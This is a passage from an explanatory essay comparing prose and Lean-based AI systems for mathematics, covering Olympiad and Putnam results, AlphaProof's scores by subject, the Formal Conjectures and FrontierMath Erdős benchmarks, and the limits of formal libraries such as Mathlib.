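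Human experts disagree too, especially about research. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians refereed AI-written solutions to ten unpublished problems for the First Proof project. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports at least two reviews for each solution. To get a set of reliable verdicts, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later started with 39 of the solutions and excluded those from one of the four AI systems. Of the remaining 30 or so, it kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. The referees chose from four grades, so some of the disagreements may have been about whether a flaw was minor.

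Experts agree more easily on competition problems with a detailed marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions separately, and their scores were close enough to use as the standard for judging models.

### Check first, then read

The strongest case for formal checking before human review is that it saves experts time. According to Jiang and colleagues, First Proof's third round, in October 2026, gave wrong solutions negative scores and blank ones zero. A wrong proof can therefore be worse than none, because experts have to read it. A kernel can reject the same proof before any expert spends time on it.

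Formal checking can also be more informative than a referee's report. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how its author's long number theory paper was returned with only a short note from a reviewer. Formalising the argument showed exactly where it broke down. Several independent checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although no journal had refereed it. People didn't need to read all the code to know that the theorem was true, but they did need to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

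This division of work is most useful when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. If the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, someone has to read those too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One obvious risk is that later theorems will build on definitions that no person has examined.

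People also read proofs to understand them, and a correct proof can still be hard to read. In First Proof's third round, the best system, ProofCouncil, passed the correctness threshold on nine of the ten problems but received full marks for exposition on only four.

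## Which mathematics each design can reach

With its largest budget, 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the past Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. The table gives the scores by subject that Hubert and colleagues report. The first two budgets are for tree search alone, and the last two include test-time learning.

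| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal-imo: number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| formal-imo: algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| formal-imo: combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam: number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam: analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam: algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
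| Putnam: linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam: geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

The percentages suggest that the Putnam test set has only about 20 problems each in geometry and linear algebra, so one problem moves either score by about 5 points. The apparent drop in geometry therefore means little.

### Why combinatorics lags

Translation into Lean cannot explain the combinatorics failures on formal-imo, because people had already written every statement in it. Combinatorics problems can still be awkward to state in Lean, as the experts found with Problem 5 of the 2024 Olympiad, and an awkward statement may lead to unwieldy proof states. Models that work in prose avoid formal statements, but they have struggled with combinatorics too. At the 2025 Olympiad, Google's and OpenAI's prose systems both failed Problem 6, a combinatorics problem, according to TBPN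 Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). The problem was also very hard for people, and 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on it.

Another explanation is that Lean has strong solver tactics for inequalities and arithmetic but few that can finish an argument about colourings or games. AlphaProof's solution to Problem A2 of the 2002 Putnam fits this explanation well. The problem is to prove that, of any five points on a sphere, at least four lie in one closed hemisphere, and it was within reach because it reduces to linear algebra and a few cases. AlphaProof writes two of the points as rows of a 3 × 3 matrix and fills the third row with zeros. The determinant is zero, so some non-zero vector v is perpendicular to both points, and they lie on the boundary shared by the hemisphere around v and the opposite one. At least two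 of the other three points lie in the same one of these hemispheres, which therefore contains at least four points. AlphaProof checks the possible signs with solver tactics such as `linarith` and `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic with whole numbers.

Many combinatorics problems also need a construction that can't be found by routine steps. In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, the task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered. On a 4 × 4 grid this takes six tiles, but five are enough, with a 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four 1 × 2 tiles around it like a pinwheel. On the full grid, the diagonal arrangement takes 4,048 tiles and the best one takes 2,112.

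AlphaProof would have to find such a construction among the few tactics its policy suggests. Giving the tree search 360 times as much computation raised its score by 23 points in number theory but only 2 in combinatorics. The small gain in combinatorics could be explained by the necessary step rarely appearing among those suggestions, or by the proofs being very long. The linear algebra score hardly improved either, although the subject's basic concepts are easy to express in Lean.

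The newer agent LEAP solved only 2 of the 8 advanced combinatorics problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, so systems that search step by step were not the only ones weak in combinatorics. Claude Code and Codex later each solved 56 of the benchmark's 60 problems, so both must have solved at least 4 of those 8. They also worked in Lean, so neither the formal statements nor the shortage of solvers had put these problems out of reach. The improvement most likely came from stronger models proposing better ideas.

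### What Mathlib leaves out

A formal prover cannot attempt a problem until someone has defined the concepts in it. Mathlib lacked many concepts that Olympiad geometry needs, so formal-imo left the subject out. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in its own specialised language.

Provers that use Lean could already solve some geometry problems. Problem A2 of the 1996 Putnam takes two circles with radii 1 and 3 and centres 10 apart, and asks where the midpoint of a segment from one circle to the other can lie. The answer is a ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2. Mathlib already had spheres, distances and midpoints, so people could state the problem in Lean, and AlphaProof solved it. Lean-IMO-Bench now includes 14 geometry problems. LEAP solved 2 of them, while Claude Code and Codex must each have solved at least 10.

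*Formal Conjectures* supplies 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks, on subjects such as the density of sets of whole numbers, Latin squares and Turing machines. Its maintainers plan to move this material into Mathlib gradually, but Mathlib's review takes time and some of the results are too specialised for the library.

A problem can also be easy to state but hard to prove because Mathlib lacks the theorems a proof would use. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that recreating standard results in Lean may take a model more work than the new argument. Missing background theory stopped LeanMarathon from formalising OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture.

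A model can sometimes get around gaps in a prover's library by finding a different proof. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a theorem, published by Agata Smoktunowicz in 2006, that a certain measure of how fast a graded algebra grows can never lie strictly between 2 and 3. The published proof is six pages long, but following it in Lean would have required three theorems missing from the library. GPT-6.2 Astra found a proof that avoids them. This was one of 56 research-level formalisation tasks, of which Astra solved 49 and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 48. Gaps in the library now seem to make formalisation harder rather than impossible, at least for the strongest models.

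### The same exams in prose and in Lean

Prose and formal systems have both attempted recent competitions, under different conditions:

| Exam | System | Solved | Time | Who wrote the formal statements | Who or what checked the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (prose) | 5 of 6 | Contest limit | Not needed | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model (prose) | 5 of 6 | Contest limit | Not needed | Former IMO medallists |
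| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover with Seed-Geometry (formal) | 5 of 6 | Four by the deadline, one later | Human experts | Lean, except in geometry |
| IMO 2025 | Aristotle (formal) | 5 of 6 | – | People | Lean, except in geometry |
| Putnam 2025 | LEAP (formal) | 12 of 12 | 822 minutes in total | – | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | h1 with GPT-5.2 (formal) | 12 of 12 | – | – | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | Numina-Lean-Agent (formal, with prose drafts) | 12 of 12 | – | – | Lean |
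| Putnam 2025 | Aristotle (formal) | 10 of 12 | – | – | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (formal) | 10 of 12 | – | – | Rocq |
| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu's model | 6 of 6 | – | – | Official IMO judging |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei's model | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |

At the 2025 Olympiad, the two prose systems each scored 35 out of 42 points. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's result and that OpenAI, which did not enter, tested its model separately in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or other tools. Liu notes that former medallists graded OpenAI's solutions. The IMO had invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of the contest, but the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language, according to a statement that Willison quotes.

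The prose systems did not need anyone to translate the problems for them, and they were much faster than AlphaProof, which had needed two to three days for each problem it solved in 2024. The advantage of the formal systems was that Lean could check their non-geometry proofs without a human grader.

Combining the two approaches helped on the 2025 Putnam. Numina-Lean-Agent solved most of the problems only after another model could give it proofs in prose, so its main difficulty had been the mathematics rather than Lean.

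In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect Olympiad scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said its score came from the official judging process, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks.

These results show what a design can do under favourable conditions, but not which design is more efficient. The companies did not disclose how much computation they used, and a time limit does not restrict how many attempts they run in parallel. Jiang and colleagues warn that scores from different systems are not interchangeable, because the problem language, translation, library and computing budget all vary. Failures are particularly hard to interpret, since a system might have succeeded with more computation. By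 the end of 2025, both kinds of system could solve most problems on these exams, so exam scores are now weak evidence of which mathematics each can reach.

### Research problems in Lean

*Formal Conjectures* is a broader test because it includes unsolved problems. Its maintainers update it as people and AI systems solve them. Some of these problems ask for an answer, such as the smallest number n with some property, as well as a proof, and the Lean statement then has a placeholder for each. Lean can check that the answer is correct but not that it is informative. A system could restate the question by defining its answer as "the smallest n with this property", and a person would have to reject it.

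On the first set of 100 solved problems, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it wrote a single proof without tools and 68% when it could use Lean. AlphaProof averaged 48.7% with 16,000 simulations, and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus reached 66%. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than all of these, at 78%. An audit found that four of the statements are unprovable as written, so no system can reach 100%.

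The first set of 100 open problems was much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them in early tests with modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen of these have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three already had solutions in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős to test a harder and more carefully chosen group of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, picked them from 652 that were open in August 2026, choosing those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The benchmark has 68 Lean conjectures, 50 of them from *Formal Conjectures*. Three concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate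 conjecture. A system may prove or disprove each one, and proving one would also settle the other two.

Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, raised its total to five, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

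One of the five was Erdős's first problem, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) have this property, and the largest is half of 2^n. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} does slightly better, because it also has 16 different subset sums but its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no by using matrices to construct sets whose largest member is as small a fraction of 2^n as desired. An agent that works in Lean can therefore find difficult constructions as well as fill in deductions.

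By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release, whose model worked mainly in prose. This suggests that finding a proof in prose first may help, especially since the release's rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result is similar to the benchmark's budget. But OpenAI used a different internal model, so the improvement may have come from the model rather than from working in prose.

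Other tests of prose systems cover more kinds of mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours each to solve ten research problems in fields from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra seven, and each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and Astra $36. These scores are far higher than those on FrontierMath Erdős, but the tests are not comparable because the First Proof problems already had unpublished solutions of at most 12 pages.

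### Problems that suit Lean

The formal benchmarks cover mathematics unevenly. Of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures*, 3,424 come from Erdős problems and 1,800 from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The collection labels 4,689 statements as number theory and 2,372 as combinatorics, but only 180 as algebraic geometry. Its maintainers acknowledge that Mathlib's coverage limits the collection and that they favour famous conjectures and Erdős problems.

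When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős statements, they took whatever people had already formalised. This selection can make formal systems look better than they are, because fields that are hard to state in Lean hardly appear. Bloom had also criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, since they vary enormously in difficulty and many of those AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. FrontierMath Erdős avoids the obscure problems, but it reflects Bloom's interests. Seven of its problems are about Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and one new idea might solve several of them.

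The choice of problems can also put formal systems at a disadvantage. When a problem is simple to state but its proof needs advanced theory, as with the unit distance problem, a model may find the right argument and fail only because it cannot write all the background theory in Lean. A low score therefore does not show that the model was unable to do the mathematics.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, without regard to Lean, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Success was therefore not confined to obscure or easily formalised problems. It was not confined to counterexamples either, which made up only 78 (21%) of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, by Leech and colleagues' count.

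Mathematical fields differ in ways that could affect both prose and formal systems. Liu describes combinatorics as heavy on technique and the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures linking number theory and geometry, as heavy on theory. Low-dimensional topology often relies on pictures that are hard to turn into rigorous arguments. Liu thinks it is unclear whether skill in one area carries over to another. A prose system can attempt problems in any of these fields, but a picture that is hard to express in Lean may also be hard to express in words.

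### Can these systems build theory?

Research often requires new concepts, but AlphaProof's design gives it little room to create them. Each action applies a tactic to a goal that someone else has stated. A tactic can introduce an object within a proof, but AlphaProof does not add definitions to the library for later theorems to use. Liu describes systems of this generation as searching "a narrow space fixed in advance". Hubert and colleagues left open whether their methods could work for theory building.

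Agents that edit whole files do not have this restriction, so formal systems are no longer limited to recombining what Mathlib already contains. LeanMarathon added 258 lemmas and theorems to formalise two papers. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, nearly seven times the length of Mathlib. Liu also reports a Lean library of about 600,000 lines for Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an external force, although they have not released the numerical part of the proof.

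Letting an agent invent definitions within a proof is also fairly safe. If the theorem's statement uses only trusted definitions, as the Riemann hypothesis does, a bad definition elsewhere cannot make a false theorem pass a sound check. At worst, the proof gets stuck, as happened when LeanMarathon used a dummy version of a number field.

Building a theory involves deciding which concepts and questions are worth studying, as well as writing the definitions that a particular theorem needs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Agents such as LEAP do propose lemmas, but to help prove a theorem that someone has given them.

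Prose systems have mostly worked on given problems too. OpenAI's model started from a list of about 4,000. But Liu describes one case in which Pharos, a team of agents that work in prose, created a framework to unify two problems, which is closer to what mathematicians mean by theory. Prose makes it easier to introduce a new concept but doesn't make the concept useful, so the remaining limit has little to do with Lean.

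Lean may make it easier to find out whether a concept is useful, because other people can try to build on it. To do so, they need definitions general enough for problems the agent never worked on, and Mathlib's reviewers often ask for this generality before they accept new material. An agent that writes millions of lines to prove one theorem has no incentive to write such general definitions, so turning its code into a library that others can use is a separate task.
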